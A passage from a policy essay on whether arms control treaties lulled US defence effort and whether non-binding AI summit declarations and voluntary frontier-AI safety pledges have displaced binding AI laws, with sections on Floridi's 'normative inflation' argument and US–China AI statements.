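The Senate never voted on SALT II, so nobody can say whether the Committee on the Present Danger had already defeated the treaty before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the ratification fight clearly had not made senators less watchful. They heard months of testimony about vulnerable missile silos and Soviet warheads, and the treaty's supporters eventually promised new weapons to try to save it.

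### Whether the public had been lulled

Support for higher defence spending rose among Americans between 1973 and 1980, which is not what we would expect if SALT and détente had lulled them. Support was already very low before SALT I was signed in 1972. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, about half of the people Gallup polled thought the country was spending too much on defence, and fewer than one in ten thought it was spending too little. In the National Opinion Research Center's General Social Survey, which asked a similar question through the 1970s, the share who answered "too little" rose from 11 percent in 1973 to 27 percent in 1978 and 56 percent in the spring of 1980.

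The hostage crisis in Tehran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan explain much of the jump in public support for higher military spending after 1978. The earlier rise is more telling because it happened before the invasion, while SALT I was in force and SALT II was being negotiated. Most Americans also told pollsters in these years that they favoured a new agreement to limit nuclear weapons, so they evidently did not think that wanting a treaty meant wanting a weaker military.

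Hawks could argue that support would have recovered sooner without détente, or that it recovered because of the Committee's warnings. The second argument has some merit, since the Committee's members constantly wrote, testified and appeared on television. But if a few dozen prominent people could undo the effect of détente in three or four years, the effect was not very strong. And by 1980 the most common mistake about Soviet power was the belief that Soviet military spending had doubled, which led people to overestimate the danger rather than feel falsely assured.

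The worry persisted after Reagan's election, even though he appointed Rostow, Nitze and Pipes to his administration. In his 1984 essay "The Reagan Road to Détente", Norman Podhoretz complained that the president was drifting back towards the policy he had promised to end. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 tested Podhoretz's prediction that arms agreements would disarm only the democracies. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, with inspectors from each side watching the other.

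## Whether treaties lowered American defence effort

Podhoretz and other hawks expected arms agreements to weaken democracies' defence efforts. If they were right, American military budgets should have fallen after treaties, or at least grown more slowly than they otherwise would have.

### The Harvard study and a longer view

The main systematic test is *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), from a Harvard project commissioned by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It checked common beliefs about arms control agreements against the history of US–Soviet negotiations. Sean Lynn-Jones wrote the chapter on lulling and stimulating effects. The study did not find that agreements generally led the United States to spend less on defence. *Foreign Affairs* summed up its evidence on this point as "quite the contrary".

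Case histories suit this question because, unlike budget totals, they can show what officials promised in return for support. But the superpowers had signed only a handful of important agreements by 1987, and wars, recessions and elections also affected the budget. The book came out in August 1987, four months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) and well before the Cold War ended, so it could not cover the period when American spending fell most clearly after a treaty.

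The sponsor's possible bias is a smaller worry. An arms control agency might welcome a finding that arms control does no harm, but in 1987 the agency served Reagan, whose administration Miller (1984) had described in *Politics over Promise* as unenthusiastic about arms control.

*Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis, used statistics to study treaties from 1816 to 1987 and found that military spending was restrained for about three years after a treaty before build-ups resumed. This restraint looks like a short-lived lulling effect, but it also followed treaties that only set humanitarian rules for fighting and did not limit arms. Spending also tended to fall shortly before governments signed arms limitation treaties, so governments that already wanted to save money may have been more willing to sign.

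### Spending before and after each treaty

The table gives American defence spending as a share of economic output, based on the federal government's historical budget tables. The figures are approximate because the government revises its estimates of output.

| Agreement | Three years before signing | Year of signing | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | 9.0% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
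| SALT I, 1972 | 8.4% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| SALT II, 1979 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| INF treaty, 1987 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| New START, 2010 | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.8% |

The share fell after every agreement except SALT II, which the Senate never approved. This pattern appears to support the hawks' argument and resembles the three years of restraint in the Rochester thesis, but the individual cases are less convincing.

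The drop in defence spending after the test ban did not last. By 1968 the Vietnam War had pushed its share of the economy back up to about 9 percent, higher than when Kennedy signed the treaty. The long decline around SALT I began as the United States withdrew from that war, and was faster in the three years before the agreement than in the three years after. After New START, American troops left Iraq, and in August 2011 Congress capped spending to reduce the deficit.

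The INF treaty is the most interesting case because it followed a large build-up. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf 2020) reports that American defence spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, from $317 billion to $426 billion (evidently adjusted for inflation), and then levelled off. The increases had stopped before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in 1987.

Some people expected agreements to bring spending down further. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, written under the first President Bush, cites an estimate by the defence analyst William Kaufmann that sweeping new accords could allow the budget to fall by nearly half by 2000. That would have been a reduction in defence effort caused partly by arms control, but the danger was shrinking too, which was a good reason to spend less. The Soviet Union had broken up by the end of 1991, and Forsberg, in *Wasting Billions*,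 quotes a 1993 Pentagon review in which the department accepted that the threat behind its old budgets had gone.

Total defence spending can obscure changes in nuclear forces. Strategic forces, meaning long-range missiles and bombers and the defences against them, took about a fifth of the Pentagon's budget in the early 1960s and less than a tenth by the late 1970s. Most of that decline came before SALT I, as the first big purchases of missiles ended. Spending on strategic forces also doesn't reflect much of the arsenal's growth, because putting several warheads on an existing missile costs much less than building several missiles. Miller reports that the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, while the Soviet number tripled.

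Defence spending is also a poor measure of vigilance. The United States could have spent more on missiles every year in the 1970s and still given too little attention to Soviet germ weapons.

### How a treaty can produce weapons

A president can win over the last few senators by backing weapons that the treaty leaves legal. Kennedy's 1963 safeguards were such a bargain, and later presidents made larger ones.

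The Pentagon's support for SALT I depended on getting new weapons, a condition that Miller calls "fairly explicit". The Trident missile submarine went ahead, but Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and it came back only under Reagan. Hawks who had accepted SALT I for the sake of new weapons could fairly say that the country had not delivered all of them.

Carter backed the MX missile in exchange for support for SALT II. His plan to make the missiles harder to hit by moving them among thousands of shelters was estimated to cost about $33 billion. The MX program continued even though the Senate never ratified the treaty.

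Arms control talks can help a weapons programme survive even before they produce a treaty. In August 1969 a Senate amendment to deny money to Safeguard, a system for shooting down Soviet missiles, failed by one vote, with the vice president breaking a tie. When critics tried again in 1970, the Nixon administration argued that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and the programme survived. The United States later built one site in North Dakota, ran it briefly and closed it because it was not worth the money.

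In 1983 a presidential commission made a similar bargaining-chip argument for the MX missile. Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration ever planned to give the missile up, and the START treaty of 1991 did not restrain it. The argument was mainly useful in Congress. Woolf also doubts the broader claim that spending on such weapons produces treaties. The Soviets walked out of the missile talks in 1983 while American defence budgets were still rising, and they made their largest concessions after Gorbachev came to power.

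New START was the treaty most clearly tied to promises of spending on nuclear weapons. The 2010 treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In return for Republican votes, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads, and more than $100 billion for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. The Senate declared in its resolution approving the treaty that the country was committed to the "modernization and replacement of its strategic nuclear delivery vehicles".

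Much of this money would have been spent anyway. The warhead programme received about $6.4 billion in 2010, or $64 billion over ten years at the same rate. The promise therefore added roughly $21 billion, less after inflation. Nobody can say how much of that increase the treaty caused, because the laboratories had old buildings and strong support in Congress before the negotiations began.

Congress provided less than the plan called for in 2012, and the administration itself requested less than planned for 2013. Funding then recovered, and by 2020 the warhead programme received about $12.5 billion a year, nearly twice as much as in 2010. There is little evidence in this part of the budget that New START made Congress complacent.

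### Political capital or the price of agreement

These bargains seem to have used up political capital if the president would have preferred not to build the weapons. Obama wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, so promising to renew the whole arsenal was a real concession. It was smaller than it appears from the sums involved, because the submarines, missiles and bombers were ageing and any president would have had to replace some of them.

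Political capital also limits what a president tries to negotiate. Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on multiple warheads in SALT I partly because, in Miller's account, winning over Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs would have taken too much political capital. Kissinger blamed the Soviets for the lack of a ban. If Miller is right, the need for military support weakened the treaty before it reached the Senate, leaving the most important weapons unrestricted.

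The bargain also helps supporters of new weapons. A Democrat who dislikes new missiles may vote for them if they come with a treaty, and may stop if the treaty disappears. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, then Trump's arms control envoy, warned that cutting nuclear programmes during talks would hand the initiative to Moscow or Beijing. He was using arms control to defend the weapons budget, much as Nixon's officials had done with Safeguard.

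"The price of agreement" is usually the better description, at least for the politicians who make the deal, because each camp accepts something it dislikes. Allies also have an interest, since the United States has promised to defend them with the forces it is negotiating about. Cameron argues that American leaders had to balance that promise against the interests they shared with Moscow.

Supporters of disarmament have more reason to complain. They campaign for a treaty and get a modest limit, but their senators vote for a generation of new weapons in the process of approving it. The treaty therefore raises defence spending, and it could also weaken protest if campaigners who have just celebrated it are reluctant to attack the terms on which it passed.

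### The case that treaties weakened modernisation

In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021), of the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, argues that presidents exaggerated what treaties would achieve and that the United States then put off replacing its weapons. The country has cut its nuclear stockpile by more than 75 percent since the Cold War, and its remaining missiles, submarines and bombers are all ageing at about the same time. Vladimir Putin said in 2020 that Russia had modernised more than 85 percent of its strategic forces.

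Trachtenberg has a point about the delay. The United States first deployed the Minuteman III missile in 1970 and still relies on it. But he also says that arms agreements "did not lead to reduced military expenditures". He presents this as a failure because supporters had promised savings, but it should reassure hawks who fear that treaties lull the United States into neglecting its defences.

The two complaints can both be true if the money went to something other than nuclear weapons. After 2001, much of it went to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. That spending would explain the old missiles even if nobody had trusted a treaty too much. Trachtenberg does not separate the two explanations.

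Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that arms control repeatedly left the United States less able to defend itself. She writes that the country deliberately slowed its nuclear programmes in the 1970s so that the Soviets could catch up, and nearly stopped modernising after the Cold War. She also says that under New START it lost "precious years" in which it could have rebuilt its weapons factories.

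Dodge's account of the 1970s is hard to reconcile with the weapons the United States built. Besides doubling its deployed warheads, it added the Minuteman III and new submarine missiles, gave its bombers a new short-range missile, and improved the Minuteman III's warhead and guidance system. It was also developing the MX, the Trident submarine, the B-1 and an air-launched cruise missile. Dodge is right that the Soviets built more. But she also traces American restraint to ideas about deterrence from the 1960s, before SALT began, so even by her account the treaties were at most part of the cause.

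Her argument is stronger for missile defence, where American effort fell after 1972. But the treaty on missile defences was meant to reduce that effort. Senators did not need false assurance about the Soviet Union to stop paying for the system, because the country had agreed to limit it and it did not work well.

Dodge's argument best fits the years after the Cold War, because American nuclear forces shrank and few new weapons replaced them. But many of her examples are not effects of treaties. The first President Bush unilaterally withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons, hoping Moscow would follow. Dodge says the United States stopped nuclear tests after Bill Clinton signed the comprehensive test ban, but the last American test came four years before the ban opened for signature. She also blames a general belief that trade would make Russia and China peaceful. That belief may well have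 lowered defence effort, but it could have done so without arms control.

New START is a mixed case. Dodge points out that Russia had more deployed warheads in 2022 than when the treaty took effect in 2011. The increase was less than 1 percent, from 1,537 to 1,549 by the official counts. The American count fell from 1,800 to 1,420, below the treaty limit. As with the navy between the wars, the United States chose to keep less than it was allowed, though the treaty may have made that choice easier to defend.

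The modernisation programme is also a difficulty for Dodge's argument. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) itself notes that Obama, who negotiated New START, began the programme and that Trump sustained it. Dodge replies, in effect, that later presidents should have sped it up as Russia and China became more threatening. She also notes that the United States spent an estimated 3.2 percent of its output on defence in 2025, less than in 2014. But New START was in force in both years, so the treaty alone cannot explain the difference.

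Her best argument is that a treaty could deprive a country of useful knowledge even if the country remained thoroughly suspicious of its rival. Officers know that they will never be allowed to deploy a weapon that a treaty forbids, so they do not like to spend scarce money studying one. Congress may refuse to fund even legal research if it seems to violate the "spirit" of an agreement. The effect would hardly appear in budget totals, because the research is cheap.

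Dodge adds that leaders who have invested in a treaty are slow to admit that the other side is cheating. She advises spending less political capital on arms control and celebrating agreements less. This would reduce the risk of false assurance, and many disarmers could agree with celebrating agreements less. But it would also make treaties harder to ratify, since presidents have usually needed both public enthusiasm and promises of new weapons to win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

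New START expired in February 2026. If it was the main thing holding back American modernisation, the work should now speed up. But Dodge says the country can no longer make enough plutonium cores for new warheads and has lost many of the skills needed to design them, which gives reason to doubt that it will, whatever Congress spends.

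## AI summit declarations and binding AI rules

New START limited warheads that inspectors could count. The declarations on artificial intelligence that governments have signed since 2023 contain few promises that anyone could check this way. Because legislators in Europe and the United States were writing binding AI rules in the same years, researchers can look for signs that the declarations replaced such rules.

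### What governments and companies promised

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The declaration set out a shared understanding of AI's dangers and opportunities, according to The Next Web, and critics immediately said it would have no real impact. Amnesty International, in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, worried that it paid lip service to human rights without mentioning governments' existing legal duties. The declaration set no deadlines and created no body to monitor the signatories.

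At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a declaration calling for safety, innovation, inclusivity and a larger network of AI safety institutes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not sign it. Sixteen companies made a more specific promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each would publish a safety framework stating at what point a model's risks become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. If safeguards could not do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The law firm Freshfields notes that the companies had to release details of their thresholds before the following summit, in France in early 2025. Nobody could penalise a company that missed the deadline.

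In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that British officials thought the text lacked "practical clarity", while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against over-regulation. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, notes that the text had nothing concrete on safety and did not mention the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, called the summit a missed opportunity but welcomed its shift away from existential threats.

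In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text about inclusive, human-centred AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi writes in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that the declaration sets no timetable, assigns no responsibilities and includes no monitoring.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to be able to shut the models down, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, but set no date. They saw value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on incident reporting would help.

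The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as initial signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

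### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the easiest of these to check. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites a civil society project called the Seoul Commitment Tracker. After the deadline of 10 February 2025, the tracker found that six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

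Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. More frameworks appeared later, and METR's list of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows 12. Of the other eight companies, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the 20 as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

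The published frameworks commit the companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which the Seoul commitments had asked companies to do.

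These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company might behave better or worse than its document suggests. The standard is also demanding for a young industry. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the demanding standard does not fully explain the low scores.

Some companies have since weakened their promise not to go ahead with a dangerous model. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before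 governments had a durable replacement.

The French company Mistral shows that a company can break such a promise with few consequences. It signed the Seoul commitments but, by the Institute's count, still had no published framework in June 2026. In November it signed the Paris Call.

### Floridi's argument

Floridi thinks there are too many international declarations on AI and too few binding rules. He compares this to a central bank printing money without the economy producing more goods. Each banknote buys less, and each new declaration likewise does less to change what people expect and do. He calls this normative inflation. A first declaration may matter because it settles what the problem is, and a second may reinforce it. By the tenth or twentieth, he thinks, a new declaration mainly signals that governments cannot get beyond declarations.

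Floridi describes a "crying wolf" effect in which people learn to expect nothing from an alarm because nobody acts on it. Unlike in Aesop's fable, where the boy lied, the wolf is real every time. The institutions lose "performative credibility", the expectation that they will follow through on what they announce, but they can still keep their legitimacy, meaning their right to govern. A summit of 88 delegations has ample legitimacy, but a company may still doubt that anything will happen if it ignores what the summit agreed.

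Floridi describes three ways in which AI summit declarations lose credibility. People grow tired of hearing that every summit is historic. Disappointment with the declarations spreads to other institutions that govern technology. And companies' incentives stay the same, so they take part in the talks, which takes little effort, and change little else. Some institutions produce declarations just to stay relevant, while powerful companies and governments may encourage the proliferation of declarations because it protects them from binding rules. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a weak text.

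The harm differs by audience. Floridi expects well-informed people to become sceptical and the general public to assume that somebody is in charge, which he calls the "governance illusion". Campaigners may recognise that a declaration is symbolic and still be harmed by it, because they spend their time on advisory panels and drafting principles. The Kellogg–Briand Pact harmed American church groups in much the same way.

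He does not object to all soft law, meaning norms without legal force. Iterative soft law leads towards binding rules, while substitutive soft law takes their place. Because the difference is easier to see afterwards, he offers four signs that a drafter can check in advance:

- a review mechanism, or a sunset clause that ends the text on a set date;
- a stated path to a binding text, with a timetable;
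- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors;
- monitoring or reporting duties, however small.

A text with none of the four is "almost certainly substitutive", but even having all four may lead nowhere if governments lose interest. Floridi judges the main texts as follows.

| Text | Floridi's reasons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | None of the four signs | Substitutive |
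| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No new institution, compliance mechanism or timetable | Substitutive |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Gained company pledges but assigned no regulatory responsibilities | Substitutive |
| Paris summit declaration, 2025 | No enforcement or binding follow-up | Substitutive |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None of the four signs | Substitutive |
| OECD AI Principles | Peer review among members; influence on the EU AI Act | Arguably iterative |

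He also says his argument fails if successive declarations have made binding agreements more likely.

Recent events fit his description of inflation. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that on 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of the most advanced systems. The Paris Call came seven weeks later. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported that in early December, several companies agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" after a meeting with King Charles III. Google signed these principles after staying out of the Paris Call. When there are so many texts, a company can look cooperative by signing only the ones that suit it, though Google may have had other reasons for its choice.

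Floridi is less convincing on how to tell the two kinds of soft law apart. He cites European data protection as the model of soft law that became binding, but does not show that the early non-binding texts had a sunset clause or a timetable. He calls the OECD principles iterative partly because of the law that followed, which a drafter could not have known in advance. He also credits AI4People with influencing the EU AI Act, and discloses that he led the initiative.

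The Seoul company commitments do well on three of his four signs. They applied to named companies, required each to publish something, and had a deadline. They lacked a path to a binding text, but by his test they are not "almost certainly substitutive". The Paris Call is a mixed case because it gives governments and developers separate duties and asks for published results, but has no review date or timetable for a treaty.

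Floridi's main historical evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. From 2004 to 2019, technology companies produced codes of conduct and ethics boards that, in his view, changed almost nothing at the top. The European Union then passed binding laws. The codes may have delayed those laws, as he believes, but their failure also gave legislators a good argument for passing the laws.

### The binding rules that came anyway

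Legislators adopted at least five binding texts on AI in the three years after Bletchley.

| Rule | Adopted | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | States must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
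| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2025 | Large developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2026 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The summits cannot have prompted the European texts, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and governments began negotiating the Council of Europe convention in 2022, both before the first summit at Bletchley. But the Bletchley summit did not reassure the European Union's negotiators so much that they gave up on binding rules. They reached a political agreement on the AI Act five weeks later.

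The convention is the only treaty among the five, and it is weak. It largely exempts national security and lets each government choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. A critic could reasonably call it symbolic, even though it is legally binding.

California's law, SB 53, is more closely connected to the summits. It requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that companies had promised in Seoul, and Stelling and colleagues report that it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Companies could break the Seoul promise without penalty in 2024, but by January 2026 it had become a legal duty in California. This looks like iterative soft law, although Anthropic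 and OpenAI had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so legislators might have borrowed the idea from them even without it.

A law can also lock in a weak voluntary pledge. Under SB 53 each company still writes its own framework, so a company that promises less has less to violate. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom was using the charge of false assurance to stop a binding rule, whereas hawks and disarmers had usually made it against treaties they thought too weak.

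SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, left out the audits. But in July 2026 Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's weaker law did not prevent Illinois from passing a stricter one, and may have made it easier to pass by showing that companies could operate under the basic duties.

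Governments also weakened other rules or proposed delaying them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that moved the RAISE Act closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Companies had also complained about the cost. Neither change depended on a claim that summit declarations had already dealt with the danger.

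### Looking for officials who preferred pledges

The clearest evidence of substitution would be an official rejecting a specific law by citing promises companies had already made. Floridi says that policymakers answer demands for regulation by pointing to governance already in progress, and that AI companies cite their own policies as proof that regulation is unnecessary. He documents no case of either.

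In November 2023, about two weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose AI models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules in the AI Act. They mainly feared that strict rules would hold back European companies such as Mistral. Because their motive was commercial, they might well have made the same proposal without the declaration. The proposal largely failed. The final law contains binding duties for general-purpose models and uses a voluntary code only as a way to show compliance.

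Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, is another possible case. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bind the companies developing the most powerful models, but its government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, leaving Britain behind California. Ministers reportedly delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, which disliked regulation and had refused to sign the Paris declaration. Opposition to binding rules, rather than reassurance from a declaration, seems to have caused both the delay and the American refusal.

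Companies have a clearer interest in offering pledges in place of binding rules. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This shows that their pledges are a poor guide to the laws they want, but not that the pledges changed anyone's vote. In experiments, modest voluntary programmes in other industries did reduce demand for regulation, even among officials.

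The United States took its most forceful action on AI without relying on any summit declaration. In June 2026, according to the Institute's index, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. An earlier Anthropic system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Officials seem to have acted faster out of alarm about what models could do than in response to any declaration, and the declarations do not seem to have reduced that alarm.

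### What the summits built

Defenders of the summits point to institutions more than to the wording of the declarations. At Bletchley, the United States and Britain announced government AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and governments backed a shared scientific report, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Some companies agreed to let the British institute test models before release. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, but they still test models. The Paris Call relies on the international network that grew out of the institutes to make evaluations comparable.

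The summits' scientific report has also continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites METR's and SaferAI's studies of company frameworks, which helps readers judge those frameworks, another product of the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* calls Bletchley the start of "an iterative process of consensus-building", but the process has not been steady. At the Paris summit in 2025, risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, and organisers discussed the scientific report in a back room. By November 2026, however, the signatories of the Paris Call were again writing about loss of control over AI systems.

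These institutions are real gains, but governments could have created them without a declaration that 28 countries had to agree on. The summit probably helped mainly by giving ministers a deadline for having something to announce, which is useful even if nobody reads the declaration afterwards.

Non-binding texts can also help while no treaty is available. In *Soft Law in International AI Governance*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue that governments are too slow to build an international regime with enforcement powers, and that soft law can influence how AI develops in the meantime. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* predicts that such texts will influence later regulation. The Seoul commitments are good evidence for this view. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but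 said formal regulation would have to back them up.

Critics of voluntary pledges do not always reject new ones. Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the study that gave company frameworks a median score of 18 percent, endorsed the Paris Call on behalf of the research group SaferAI. Csernatoni (2024), by contrast, had already called the mix of summits, declarations and voluntary commitments a "governance spectacle".

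By Floridi's test, the evidence is mixed. No summit declaration has led to a binding international agreement, and work on the one AI treaty began before the Bletchley summit. But the company pledges made in Seoul probably made binding domestic laws somewhat more likely. Floridi counts European laws as successes for earlier soft law, so it would be odd to exclude California's, even if he was writing about international agreements.

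### Whether the public feels reassured

Floridi's governance illusion requires the public to believe that someone has the problem under control. The available polls cover AI in general, and no pollster appears to have asked whether people have heard of the summit declarations or feel safer because of them.

In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit. It was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025. If the declarations had calmed many people, this share should have fallen further, although growing alarm about AI could have hidden a calming effect. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 58 percent of Americans worried more that their government would regulate AI too little than too much.

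A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries gives Floridi some support. About 70 percent thought AI needed regulation, but 43 percent thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Many of those people lived in countries with no specific law on advanced AI, so some were probably falsely assured. However, the question was about laws, and people who have never heard of a summit may assume that ordinary consumer protection covers AI.

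Campaigners have also stayed active since the AI summits began, whereas American protest against nuclear weapons faded within a year of the test ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 after three AI summits, asked governments for international limits on unacceptable AI risks. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations supported it. But signing a letter takes much less effort than organising a march, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much pressure legislators feel.

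## US–China statements on AI

The United States and China build the most capable AI models, so a promise between them could matter more than a declaration from dozens of governments. Since 2023 their leaders have agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. These commitments are all declaratory, and the two governments have not agreed on a way to check whether the other is keeping them.

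### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Their officials held one round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

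Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Chinese officials saw the talks as another way to stabilise relations with Washington, like earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans wanted to manage specific national security risks. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement, so the meeting gave the public little reason to feel reassured.

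On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The Lima statement was new mainly because China joined. It probably has little depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define as how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done without it. Outsiders do not know what Chinese planners had considered, but a leader as protective of his authority as Xi is unlikely to have wanted a machine to decide when to launch.

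The promise also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep the promise while using AI to interpret radar signals, rank targets and recommend a response to a president who has a few minutes to decide.

The Lima statement probably did not take the place of a stronger agreement, because China had suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The statement cannot have used up much political capital either, since Biden had two months left in office and did not need the Senate's approval.

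China continued to build up its nuclear arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at more than 600 warheads by mid-2024, about 100 more than a year earlier. Neither country had given up an activity that could move elsewhere, so this is not displacement in the strict sense. Congress did not treat human control of nuclear weapons as a settled matter, and in December 2024 it passed a defence law stating that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a nuclear order.

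### The talks resume

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the president considered open lines of communication vital to managing the relationship with China (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). But dialogue on AI soon lapsed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found the team uninterested.

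In the spring of 2026, the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear of losing the AI race and expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

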